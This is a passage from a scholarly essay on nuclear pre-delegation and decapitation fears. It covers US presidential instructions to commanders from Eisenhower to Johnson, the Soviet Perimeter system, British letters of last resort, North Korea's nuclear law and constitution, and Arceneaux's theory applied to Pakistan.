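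The fourth emergency fits less well. In December 1958 Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. His national security adviser, Gordon Gray, replied that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed the US army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could therefore have started a nuclear war. Burr considers this consistent with Eisenhower's idea of deterrence and with NATO's plans at the time, which called for early use of nuclear weapons in a large European war.

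That suggests doctrine as an alternative explanation to vulnerability. In 1956 the government adopted a policy of integrating nuclear weapons with the other weapons in its arsenal, and the same paragraph of the policy provided for the president to authorise their use in advance (The President and the Bomb, *NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*). Commanders ordinarily decide when to use the weapons they hold, so a government that regards nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal may let commanders decide about those too, whether or not it expects to lose its capital. Doctrine explains the fourth emergency better than the fear of decapitation does, but it doesn't explain why commanders had to telephone first or why their authority expired.

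The instructions may also have been meant to restrain commanders. The National Security Archive, introducing papers it released in 1998, argued that presidents issued the instructions partly to make an all-out nuclear exchange less likely. The instructions did not authorize anyone to bomb the Soviet Union in response to an attack on American forces abroad. Without them, a commander who had lost contact with Washington could have used his weapons on his own judgement, much as LeMay intended to do in 1950. Feaver and Geers also consider pre-delegation compatible with civilian control, since elected leaders keep the legal right to decide and can make the terms as strict as they like.

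Some historical evidence supports this reading. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. None of the released instructions allowed a commander to attack the Soviet Union first. On this view, Eisenhower's written conditions addressed both the danger that an attack would eliminate the country's leadership and the danger that generals would act on their own plans.

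Confidence was also a reason for delegating. According to Bundy, Eisenhower believed that a decision to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. Burr adds that Eisenhower had great confidence in his senior commanders and did not think Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves. Burr quotes the political scientist Peter Roman, who asked why civilian leaders "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area". Part of the answer may be that Eisenhower thought the emergency unlikely and his commanders reliable, which fits Narang's view that the United States delegated out of confidence as well as fear.

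### Torpedoes, gunboats and silence

Eisenhower still worried about how the arrangement could go wrong. At the meeting in December 1958, he imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier and wondered whether the commander would then decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He cited the 1937 sinking of the American gunboat *Panay* by Japanese aircraft in China as the kind of incident he did not want to see escalate. If Chinese bases threatened American forces, he was willing to hit the bases, but not to hit the city of Chungking with big weapons. He also felt that control over the weapons was weakening as the services spread them around the world. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that dispersal did reduce control, but that weapons stored elsewhere might not arrive in time. The State Department's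 *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows in that exchange what was later called the always/never dilemma.

Officials answered Eisenhower's questions by saying that the draft set out only principles and that each commander's orders would deal with such cases. He took the paper away to study it. A year later he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defence, that he wanted someone to brief the commanders in person so that all were "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of the instructions.

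Lay had found more specific gaps that September. The draft treated a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port as an attack. It also allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether an attacker in a Middle Eastern war might instead come from a country in the region. Another clause let commanders strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which he warned could amount to retaliation if the weapons had a long range. An earlier draft of the *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, held by The President and the Bomb, had tried to prevent excess by limiting commanders to the size and number of weapons necessary, but it still left each commander to decide how many he needed.

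John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, predicted that word of the instructions would leak and that allied governments would respond by restricting the use of nuclear weapons or even trying to expel American forces. Eisenhower therefore kept the instructions secret.

The Atlantic commander's orders allowed him to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" if he had tried every channel and failed to get through. The orders' section on retaliation appears to refer back to the same procedure for confirming an attack. If so, a sufficiently complete communications failure would have both activated his authority and supplied the evidence for using it. Nobody mentions this risk in the released papers. The false-alarm calculation in the previous section treated a fault in the warning system and a loss of contact as separate events, but under these orders a single communications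 failure could have been both.

### Coded locks and flying headquarters

Kennedy learned of the instructions the day before his inauguration and left them in force. According to Burr, he did so because he did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings. Ten days after the inauguration, Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

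In June 1962 Kennedy did order coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in late 1960 had found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, with little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off. General Leon Johnson, one of LeMay's colleagues, once asked an Italian colonel at a missile base whether he would be able to fire if he were deranged. The colonel replied indignantly that nobody in his family had been deranged since the year 1200. SAC's own weapons received coded locks later. Because the NATO weapons received them first, it seems that officials feared unauthorised use most where allied crews, as well as American ones, had access to the bombs.

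How much these locks limited delegation depended on who held the codes. They stopped a pilot or a mutinous battery from using a bomb without a senior commander's release, but they did not necessarily stop the senior commander, whom Eisenhower's instructions had authorised.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led the government both to delegate nuclear authority and to guard against unauthorized use. Feaver and Geers write that General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces, received prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Kennedy also had the Joint Chiefs remind the crews of the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey not to fire without his specific order, even if they came under attack.

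From February 1961, SAC also guarded against decapitation by keeping an aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air day and night. It carried a general and his staff, who could command the force if SAC's headquarters in Nebraska were destroyed. The government prepared similar aircraft for the president. Both measures reduced the chance that an attack would leave the weapons without orders, but only the president's aircraft clearly substituted for delegation, because it kept the decision with the president or a lawful successor. Looking Glass could relay a president's order, but if no president was left to give one, the general on board would have needed authority from another source, most obviously pre-delegation. Looking Glass made delegation more useful in that case, because the delegate was more likely to survive.

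Johnson approved the updated instructions in March 1964, three years after Looking Glass began flying, so the aircraft had not made them unnecessary. At a briefing that month, Johnson's military aide said that if commanders could reach neither the president nor a vice-president, power would lie with Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that there was no vice-president at the time and the Speaker of the House was legally next in line. Johnson's advisers evidently cared more about finding someone who could take charge of a war than about following the order of succession.

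That September Barry Goldwater, Johnson's Republican opponent, said publicly that commanders had some advance authority. Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him this was inaccurate and advised him to admit that instructions existed for a few special contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the statement. His public denial is good evidence that the delegation was not meant to deter the Soviet Union.

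### The changes of October 1968

By 1968 the instructions were code-named Furtherance. On 14 October the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, asked Johnson to change them. According to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack and the president was dead or missing. Clifford wanted commanders to be able to answer a small or accidental attack with a limited response, and to direct it at one country instead of both. He also wanted them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

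It isn't entirely clear what the old orders required. Burr reads them as demanding a full nuclear response even to a conventional attack. But the notes list the full response separately from the nuclear reply to a conventional attack, and Bundy's 1964 summary had said that if forces abroad were assaulted, the reply would be limited to the hostile forces. The orders may therefore have called for a much smaller response to a conventional attack than the destruction of two countries.

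Clifford's changes reduced the force a commander could use on his own authority but required more judgement from him. Under the old orders he only had to establish that an attack had taken place. Now he also had to work out who was responsible and choose a suitable response, possibly after Washington had been destroyed and with uncertain information. Senior commanders still held the emergency authority, and Clifford still described its purpose as preventing a breakdown in the chain of command.

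Burr notes that American nuclear superiority had disappeared during the 1960s as the Soviet Union built forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. If delegation depended only on vulnerability, Johnson should have widened it, but he narrowed it. An unwanted strike had become far more dangerous because the Soviet Union could now answer it, and this gave him a reason to narrow the orders even if Washington was as exposed as ever. The United States had also become less vulnerable in one respect. McNamara had backed a fleet of 41 submarines with 16 missiles each, partly as a reserve that could threaten Soviet cities after a Soviet first strike. With such a reserve at sea, a commander had less reason to fire everything at once.

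Technology was at most a partial substitute for delegation. Johnson renewed the delegation even though the Looking Glass airborne command post had been flying for more than seven years. Distrust of the military explains Truman's tight control of the bombs and some of Bundy's warnings, but it does not fit the events of 1968. The split between officers and civilians that Feaver and Geers describe did not appear that year. The Joint Chiefs and the field commanders had reviewed the proposal, and the Chiefs recommended it.

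Doctrine had also moved away from early nuclear use. McNamara had long advised Kennedy and Johnson against using nuclear weapons first, and in 1967 NATO's defence ministers had retreated from the idea of an automatic nuclear response. This shift helped to end the advance authority to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, the fourth emergency in Eisenhower's instructions, which early-use doctrine may have helped to produce. Commanders kept the authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which the fear of decapitation explains best.

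### What stayed in place

Orders sent to commanders in November 1968 let a commander's personal authority pass to someone else if he was unavailable. They also reminded commanders of the air-defence authority in effect since 1956. By 1968 missiles had overtaken bombers as the main threat to the United States, and nuclear air-defence weapons could do little against missiles. Eisenhower's first delegation had outlasted much of the danger that prompted it, perhaps because officials saw little risk in keeping it.

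Johnson's staff left the Furtherance papers for the incoming Nixon administration, and the available records do not show whether Nixon changed the instructions. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the authority it had delegated since the 1950s. The Soviet arsenal was by then much larger than under Eisenhower, so the plan was probably not a response to a reduced threat. American planners were still discussing pre-delegation in the 1980s as one answer to decapitation. Presidents Carter and Reagan also developed elaborate plans to keep a lawful successor alive, which Burr regards as another attempt to solve the same problem.

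The public does not know whether any pre-delegation remains in force. When the appeals panel released Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, it withheld some passages, apparently because the Defense Department objected that they related to war plans still in effect.

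## Retaliation after the leadership is dead: the Soviet Perimeter system, British letters and North Korean law

Eisenhower prepared for the danger of decapitation by giving conditional authority to a few senior commanders. Three other governments have also prepared to retaliate after their leaders are dead. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a network of sensors, bunkers and radio-carrying rockets that could pass the decision to launch to a few duty officers. British prime ministers handwrite letters to the captains of their missile submarines. North Korea passed a law in 2022 under which a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

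All three governments feared losing their leaders and their communications, but their arrangements differ a great deal, above all in whether a living person makes the last decision and whether that person may refuse. That fear alone is therefore unlikely to determine how much authority agents receive.

### The reported sequence

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter, is the main source for what outsiders know about it. He described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose article appeared in *Wired* in 2009. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, Thompson wrote that Yarynich thought his openness put him at risk. In Thompson's account the system worked like this:

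1. Senior officials switched it on in a crisis. In peacetime it could not start the sequence.
2. Sensors then looked for the seismic shocks, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors found them, the system checked whether its links to the General Staff, the Soviet military headquarters, still worked.
4. If the links worked and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down. The designers assumed that someone was still alive to give orders.
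5. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed directly to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing every rank in between.
6. Those officers could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

The rockets could transmit from high above the country even if an attack had destroyed the cables and antennas below, and the bunker provided for the loss of leaders. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* calls the definitive work on the subject, gives the same main conditions: advance permission, evidence of nuclear explosions and the loss of all contact.

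Perimeter was therefore a form of pre-delegation, but with stricter conditions than some American commanders had. A dead communications line could be enough for the Atlantic commander to assume an attack, but Perimeter also required its sensors to detect explosions.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much protection this gives. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that leaders switch the system on, a 1 per cent chance that the sensors then falsely report explosions, a 5 per cent chance that the links fail at the same time, and a 50 per cent chance that the officers fire. If these events are independent, the chance of an unwanted launch is about 1 in 80,000 a year. If whatever fooled the sensors always cut the links too, the chance rises to 1 in 4,000. Heavy conventional bombing could both shake the ground and break the cables, which may be why the designers included radiation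 sensors.

### The automatic version

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether anyone in the bunker had to decide to launch. In 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers that in a crisis the system could launch the missiles by itself, even if every command centre was gone. Yarynich insisted that people made the final decision. Some of the disagreement may be about what "automatic" means. Everything up to the handover could run without human help, so the word might describe either that part or the whole process.

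Another explanation is that there were two designs. Viktor Surikov, who had worked at a Soviet missile institute, told the same interviewers that he and his colleagues had designed a trigger that needed no human. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer of the General Staff, rejected it. If Surikov is right, Korobushin may have described a system that the Soviet Union designed but never put into service.

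The designers had understandable reasons for wanting a system that did not depend on a human decision. From 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could hit Moscow within minutes. Three elderly Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, so the person expected to decide in those minutes might have been seriously ill. A duty officer might also refuse to launch. Yarynich told Hoffman that a lieutenant colonel in the bunker, with half the world already destroyed, could reasonably see no point in destroying the rest, and that he would not have launched in that officer's place.

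A machine would have removed that doubt, but also the last chance for someone to notice a mistake. We can only infer Akhromeyev's reasons. He may have distrusted the sensors or not wanted the General Staff to lose control of its missiles to the engineers' equipment. Soviet weapons designers and the industrial officials above them often had more influence than the General Staff over what the country built. Their ambitions may therefore be part of why Perimeter was built, along with fear of decapitation, but the military seems to have prevailed on whether to automate the launch decision.

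The result only partly fits the hypothesis. A government that greatly feared decapitation delegated the decision to launch, but it seems to have rejected the broadest delegation available.

### Did Perimeter calm Soviet leaders?

Yarynich also said that the system's main purpose was to restrain his own side. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's article, in which Yarynich and a second source, Zheleznyakov, explain that guaranteed retaliation was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early or, in Zheleznyakov's words, to "cool down all these hotheads".

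A leader who hears that enemy missiles are on the way has a few minutes to choose between firing on a warning that may be false and waiting for an attack that may kill everyone able to give the order. Perimeter's defenders argue that it offered another choice, which was to switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, as it was in 1983, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch. If the missiles did arrive, the country would still retaliate, even if its leaders were dead.

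This would also explain why Moscow did not announce Perimeter during the Cold War. A secret delegate does not deter a rival, as the earlier illustration showed, but a system meant to reassure Soviet leaders would work even if no American knew about it. The analyst Bruce Blair described Perimeter publicly only in 1993.

On the earlier numbers, the benefit could be large. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a convincing false warning reached the leaders, and Perimeter lowered the chance that they would fire in response from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, it would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of accidental war. That is four times the 1 in 4,000 chance it added in the worse of the two cases above.

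The calming effect was probably not that strong. Perimeter preserved the order to retaliate but did not protect the missiles. According to Warrior Maven, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said that when the system operates "we will have little left", because only missiles that survive the first attack can respond to it. A leader who expected to lose most of the missiles in their silos would still have been tempted to fire on warning. The Soviet armed forces prepared extensively for launch on warning as well as for retaliation after an attack.

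The best-known later test, in January 1995, was ambiguous. Ten years after Perimeter entered service, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a launch. He did not fire, but his officers had followed the procedure for launch on warning, which Perimeter was supposed to make less urgent, and no public record shows that anyone switched Perimeter on. The evidence for the calming effect is the later testimony of a few people, including one of the builders. The effect is plausible as a motive, but there is no known crisis in which a Soviet or Russian leader waited because of Perimeter.

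Moscow kept Perimeter after losing one of its strongest reasons for having it. A treaty signed in 1987 removed the Pershing II missiles from Europe by 1991, yet Yesin said years later that Perimeter was working and had "even been improved". Some of the vulnerability remained, because missiles from American submarines could still reach Moscow quickly.

### A letter in a safe

Each British missile submarine carries a letter that the captain should open only if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country and killed everyone in authority. According to Forces News, the prime minister writes the same text by hand to all four captains, and each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Prime ministers write the letters when they take office. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes the classified briefings they receive first, in which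 officials explain how many people one submarine's missiles could kill.

Outside accounts usually list four instructions the prime minister may give the captain: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command. The list may be neither official nor complete. In July 2026, as Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer, the Ministry of Defence said in response to a freedom-of-information request that it held no document setting out the options, Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*.

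The letters' contents stay secret. Only James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, has given a clue, hinting in an interview that he would have ordered retaliation. Naval Gazing (2026), which recounts this, adds that nobody can exchange the letters while a boat is on patrol. When Tony Blair took office in 1997, he was annoyed that one submarine had left port shortly before with the letter of his predecessor, John Major. For some weeks, that boat's captain would have taken final orders from a former prime minister.

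The episode points to a weakness in any order written for use after its author's death. The prime minister doesn't know who will attack, why, or what will be left to save. In the models of delegation described earlier, a principal who knows so little should let the better-informed agent choose, as the instruction "use your own judgement" does. But a submarine captain may not know much more, because the attack that killed the government would also have cut off most of the captain's sources of information.

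British Trident missiles have no coded locks, as UK Defence Journal confirms, so the crew could launch before anyone opened the safe holding the letter. The letter therefore gives or withholds the right to act, but not the ability. *The bomber will always get through* (Thin Pinstriped Line, 2024) argues that the letters matter far less than people assume. That seems correct for deterrence, since an enemy has to fear a hidden and fully armed submarine whatever the letter contains. The letter matters more as a restraint. Without it, a captain who had lost contact would be in the position LeMay was in around 1950, with usable weapons and no instructions.

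That restraint weakens deterrence somewhat, because a rival knows that the letter may forbid retaliation. If the rival expects a captain who is cut off to fire only half the time, the threshold in the earlier illustration rises from 11 to 20 per cent. British governments have evidently accepted the weaker deterrence.

False alarms are less dangerous on a submarine than in Moscow. A submarine that the enemy cannot find loses nothing by waiting, so the captain can spend hours or days trying to find out what has happened. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The captain would not mistake a transmitter failure for the country's destruction, because there is time to try other channels. Britain's delegation therefore has to address the loss of leaders and communications, but not time pressure.

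The law is less settled. Edwards (2020), in *Hand on the button sub chiefs ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack*, reports a dispute between two former submarine commanders about an order to strike first. Gower denied that a captain who obeyed would be in legal jeopardy. Robert Forsyth replied that this left captains in an "impossible position". The dispute also bears on the letters, because a captain told to retaliate can at least point to an order, while one told to use personal judgement would have no superior to share the responsibility.

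Vulnerability explains why Britain needs some such arrangement, but not why the captain may receive so much discretion. Giving a captain that discretion requires a high degree of trust in the navy. Britain did not take the authority back when the Soviet Union collapsed, possibly out of habit, since the letters cost nothing and each prime minister inherits the custom. Another possible reason is that Britain came to depend more on its submarines after it retired its last air-dropped nuclear bombs in 1998.

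### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea had disclosed very little about its nuclear command system before 2022. A 2013 law gave Kim Jong Un sole final authority as supreme commander, but the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System* found in 2019 that the country had officially declared nothing about how command worked in practice.

The new law, adopted on 8 September 2022, replaced the 2013 law. The state news agency KCNA's announcement, *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022), presented it as a policy for preventing war. The law's third article covers command in three clauses. One gives Kim, as head of state affairs, sole power over nuclear weapons. Another creates a command organisation, whose members he appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about them. The last provides for an automatic and immediate strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an attack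 by hostile forces places the command system "in danger".

Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, reads the clause as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike by showing that it would not neutralise the country's nuclear weapons. She notes that American and South Korean forces have simulated such strikes in joint exercises. South Korea also has a plan called Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation that targets the North's leaders, and another, Kill Chain, for destroying its missiles before launch.

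Specialists disagree about what "automatically" means:

- Kim might hand commanders a recorded or written order when he fears an imminent attack. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) considers this closest to the law. Surviving leaders would not review the order, which would send available weapons from chosen sites to chosen targets.
- A machine might send the order. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that North Korea will probably try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. He thinks it would be excessive to read the clause as pre-delegation.
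- A senior official might authorise the strike if Kim were killed, as the analyst Ankit Panda suggested in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

These readings imply very different amounts of delegation. A deputy would have real authority, whereas officers with a recorded order would be expected simply to carry it out, like a British captain whose letter could contain only one instruction.

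Kim has a domestic reason to prefer the recorded order, which would let him threaten retaliation after his death without sharing power. The 38 North study set out five ways launch authority could pass beyond him, and the other four all carried political risks. Naming a successor might create a rival. Pre-delegating to generals would suggest that someone else was fit to make the decision, and Kim has replaced his senior officers much more often than his father or grandfather did.

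That explanation gives distrust of his own agents as much weight as the threat from abroad, but the evidence for it is mixed. *North Korea's Nuclear Command and Control Estimate* found that the ruling party had tightened its control over the army since Kim Jong Il's time. But it found few specific signs that the leadership had become more worried about coups or disobedience, and concluded that the security situation was pushing the country towards delegative control.

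In 2017, five years before the law, Narang and Panda wrote in War on the Rocks that states under severe threat are tempted to choose systems that "fail deadly", and that North Korea was probably one of these states. They had little information about its command system and reasoned mainly from its circumstances. The law went in the direction they expected, which supports the hypothesis if the law describes the real command system.

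### What changed in 2026

North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026. Reddy (2026) reports in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* that the South Korean government released the text in May and the North put it online in November. In *North Korea drops new constitution*, Cole (2026) lists Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces as one of the four main changes.

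Article 89 now puts Kim in command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the country's top government body, and lets him delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) describes this as the first time North Korea has mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the provision very probably just publicises plans that have existed for years.

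The article says only that Kim "may" delegate, so he need not. He appointed the people who would receive the authority, and their organisation answers to the commission he chairs. The arrangement looks most like conditional control, but Article 89 covers only the right to use the weapons. It doesn't specify when the organisation, or anyone below it, would receive working weapons and codes.

News reports in May confused North Korea's constitution with its 2022 law. Fox News presented the automatic strike as part of an updated policy, and Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* placed it in the constitution. The sentence they were referring to matches the 2022 law almost word for word. Article 89 of the constitution, as the Institute for the Study of War translates it, does not provide for an automatic strike.

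Some observers attributed the change to events in Iran. In The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*, the historian Andrei Lankov called the American and Israeli attacks that killed much of Iran's leadership "the wake-up call", though he acknowledged that the policy may have existed before. Those attacks cannot have prompted a clause that North Korea published in 2022. They could have encouraged Kim to add the option to delegate, or to publicise it, but the Institute for the Study of War points to longer-running causes. South Korea's ability to strike precisely has grown, and North Korea has scattered its weapons among mobile launchers that could lose touch with Pyongyang in a war.

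North Korea was still issuing warnings in September 2026, when a ministry spokesperson said that closer American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response*).

### A working arrangement or a threat

The published law is weak evidence of what North Korean officers would do, because a vulnerable state has much to gain from bluffing. Davenport calls the parliament that passed the law largely symbolic and doubts that the law would constrain the government if circumstances changed.

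Some evidence suggests that North Korea has a functioning command system. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, cites estimates that the country has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. He writes that its forces regularly simulate nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea, and that these exercises show proficiency in authenticating orders. But exercises in which launch crews receive Kim's order are weak evidence of what the crews would do if no order came.

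A Perimeter-like machine seems unlikely in North Korea for now. Lee notes that the country's early-warning system is weak, and there is no published evidence that it has an equivalent of the Soviet sensors and command rockets. Giving a few commanders sealed orders would be much easier. Kim could do it in an afternoon, and satellites would not detect it. The lack of visible equipment therefore makes a machine less likely but barely changes the likelihood of sealed orders.

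Such a plan might still fail. As 38 North pointed out in 2022, if Kim waits too long to issue the order, a single strike could kill him and prevent the retaliation he promised. Warheads may also be stored apart from missiles to prevent unauthorised use, in which case someone must bring them together before launch. An enemy who noticed these weaknesses might not be deterred, and Kim, knowing this, might feel pressure to fire before he lost the chance.

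Even a suspicion that the plan exists can deter, however, so he doesn't need the enemy to be sure. The public record is consistent with either a simple pre-arranged order or a bluff, and an American planner would probably have to treat either one as real.

The automatic clause also does little to address another of Kim's fears, losing a war at the front. In February 2026 North Korea displayed 50 new launchers for what it describes as nuclear-capable artillery. Kelly, in *North Korea Has A Fog of Nuclear War Problem*, argues that units using such weapons would quickly lose touch with Pyongyang, so Kim must let their commanders decide when to fire if he wants the weapons to be useful. Those commanders might fire too early, gain political influence, or even sell the weapons. Kelly sees no sign that Kim has decided what to do. Kim has not announced a wider delegation, which suggests that greater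 danger does not always produce one.

### The three arrangements compared

The table sets out what each government has arranged or announced. The entries for Perimeter follow Yarynich's account.

| | Perimeter | British letters | North Korean law of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of vulnerability | Loss of leaders, communications and time | Loss of leaders and communications | Loss of leaders and communications |
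| Who or what decides last | Duty officers in a bunker | The submarine's captain, guided by the letter | Unclear; probably a plan fixed in advance |
| Room to hold fire | Yes in practice, since the officers must act | Yes, if the letter orders or allows it | None in the text |
| What the rival knew | Nothing official during the Cold War | That letters exist, but not what they contain | The published text, but not the procedure |
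| Guard against false alarms | Off in peacetime; sensors, a check for contact and a human decision | Time to wait and check from a hidden boat | None published |

The discretion left to officers corresponds more closely to the leadership's trust in them than to its fear of attack. Britain trusts its submarine captains greatly and may leave them the whole decision. The Soviet General Staff let its duty officers choose whether to fire, but only after several conditions had been met. Kim, who may be the most exposed of the three and has replaced his generals most often, has published a rule that leaves nobody any choice.

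Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on how we understand delegation to a fixed plan. Such a plan gives officers little freedom, so in that sense Kim has kept authority to himself. But once he is dead, nobody can legally change the plan or call it off, which makes it harder to supervise than a human delegate. Fear of decapitation seems to explain why each government arranged, or at least announced, a way to decide on retaliation after its leaders' deaths. How much each government trusted its own people better explains whom or what it chose to make that decision.

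The missing safeguard is most worrying in the North Korean case, because the condition for an automatic strike is so loose. Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect nuclear explosions, and a British captain has to conclude that the country has been destroyed. The North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, which could be a conventional missile aimed at a communications bunker. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, warned soon after the law appeared that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable. South Korea's Kill Chain plan is meant to stop a nuclear attack before it starts, but if the North Korean law is applied as written, carrying out the plan could trigger the automatic strike.

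## Pakistan, India, South Africa and China: the enemy abroad against the threat at home

North Korea's leader has to worry about both a stronger enemy abroad and his own officers at home. A ruler who expects to lose a war has reason to give field commanders usable nuclear weapons early, but if he also expects a coup, he has reason to keep the weapons away from anyone with troops. If fear of an enemy were enough to produce delegation, vulnerable states would delegate even if their leaders distrusted their generals. Pakistan, India, apartheid South Africa and China are cases where this can be checked.

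Arceneaux studied what he calls regional nuclear powers, the states other than the United States and the Soviet Union that have built arsenals of their own. He asks three questions about each, in a fixed order:

1. Does the state have a neighbour with superior conventional forces? The enemy must be close, the ground must favour an attacker, and the advantage must be large enough to win quickly.
2. Do threats at home, such as coups, armed rebellion or mass protest, endanger the regime?
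3. How much autonomy do the armed forces have? Signs of autonomy include choosing their own senior commanders, writing their own doctrine and holding posts that shape defence policy.

The last question matters only if the answers to the other two are both no. The table gives his prediction for each combination of answers and the states he places there.

| Stronger neighbour | Threat to the regime at home | Military autonomy | Predicted control | States |
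|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not considered | Delegative | France until 1991 |
| Yes | Yes | Not considered | Conditional | Pakistan, North Korea |
| No | Yes | Not considered | Assertive | South Africa |
| No | No | High | Delegative | Britain, France since 1991, Israel |
| No | No | Low | Assertive | India, China |

A weak state can deter an invasion by giving local commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, which makes nuclear use more likely. An enemy that could overrun a border district in two days then has to reconsider. Leaders who fear for their own position at home, by contrast, want to keep control of the warheads, to deny rivals that power and to protect the weapons from people who threaten the regime. In a state that faces neither threat, Arceneaux expects the armed forces to hold the weapons if civilians rarely interfere in military affairs. He argues that the armed forces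 prefer this because they can then plan in detail and depend less on politicians in a crisis.

Only the first of these questions concerns vulnerability to an enemy, and it covers only the risk of losing a war. None covers the fear of decapitation. Eisenhower gave commanders authority in case they could not reach him, whereas a state with a stronger neighbour delegates partly to make the neighbour doubt that anyone can restrain the commanders.

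### What Feaver and Sagan expected

Feaver had offered two explanations in the early 1990s. He expected states with stable relations between civilians and soldiers to delegate more, because their leaders could trust officers to obey. Where those relations were unstable, he expected leaders to keep control of the weapons themselves. He also expected delegation to increase with "time-urgency", the degree to which a state believes its weapons must be ready for rapid use. A small arsenal and a nuclear-armed enemy increase time-urgency, because weapons that are not fired early may be destroyed. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about vulnerable arsenals in 2000. He also wrote about militaries' preference for offensive plans, which Arceneaux drew on for his third question.

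The argument about vulnerable arsenals closely resembles the hypothesis that frightened principals delegate. Arceneaux objects that the older explanations do not establish which factor prevails when two conflict. If a state is exposed and its generals are unruly, the first factor predicts delegation and the second predicts refusal.

He also gives an explanation based on doctrine, which he takes mainly from Narang's work. A state that plans to use nuclear weapons early in a war must get them to its commanders early, while one that plans only to retaliate can wait.

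### Pakistan: apart in peacetime, ready early in a crisis

Pakistan lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in a war with India in December 1971, and its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, started a nuclear weapons programme the next month. The military imbalance has persisted. Arceneaux, in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, calculates that after the two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India spent about $44 billion a year on its armed forces and Pakistan about $8 billion. Pakistan's major cities and supply lines lie near the border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked on arms control in Pakistan's nuclear programme, told Arceneaux that Indian forces would break through decisively within one to two weeks. Some analysts think this picture overstates India's advantage.

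Within Pakistan, the army has taken power four times, and each new government also tried to take control of the nuclear programme. Bhutto put a close friend in charge of the atomic energy commission. General Zia ul-Haq overthrew him in 1977 and put the programme under the armed forces. Bhutto's daughter Benazir became prime minister in 1988 only after agreeing, among other things, not to change nuclear policy.

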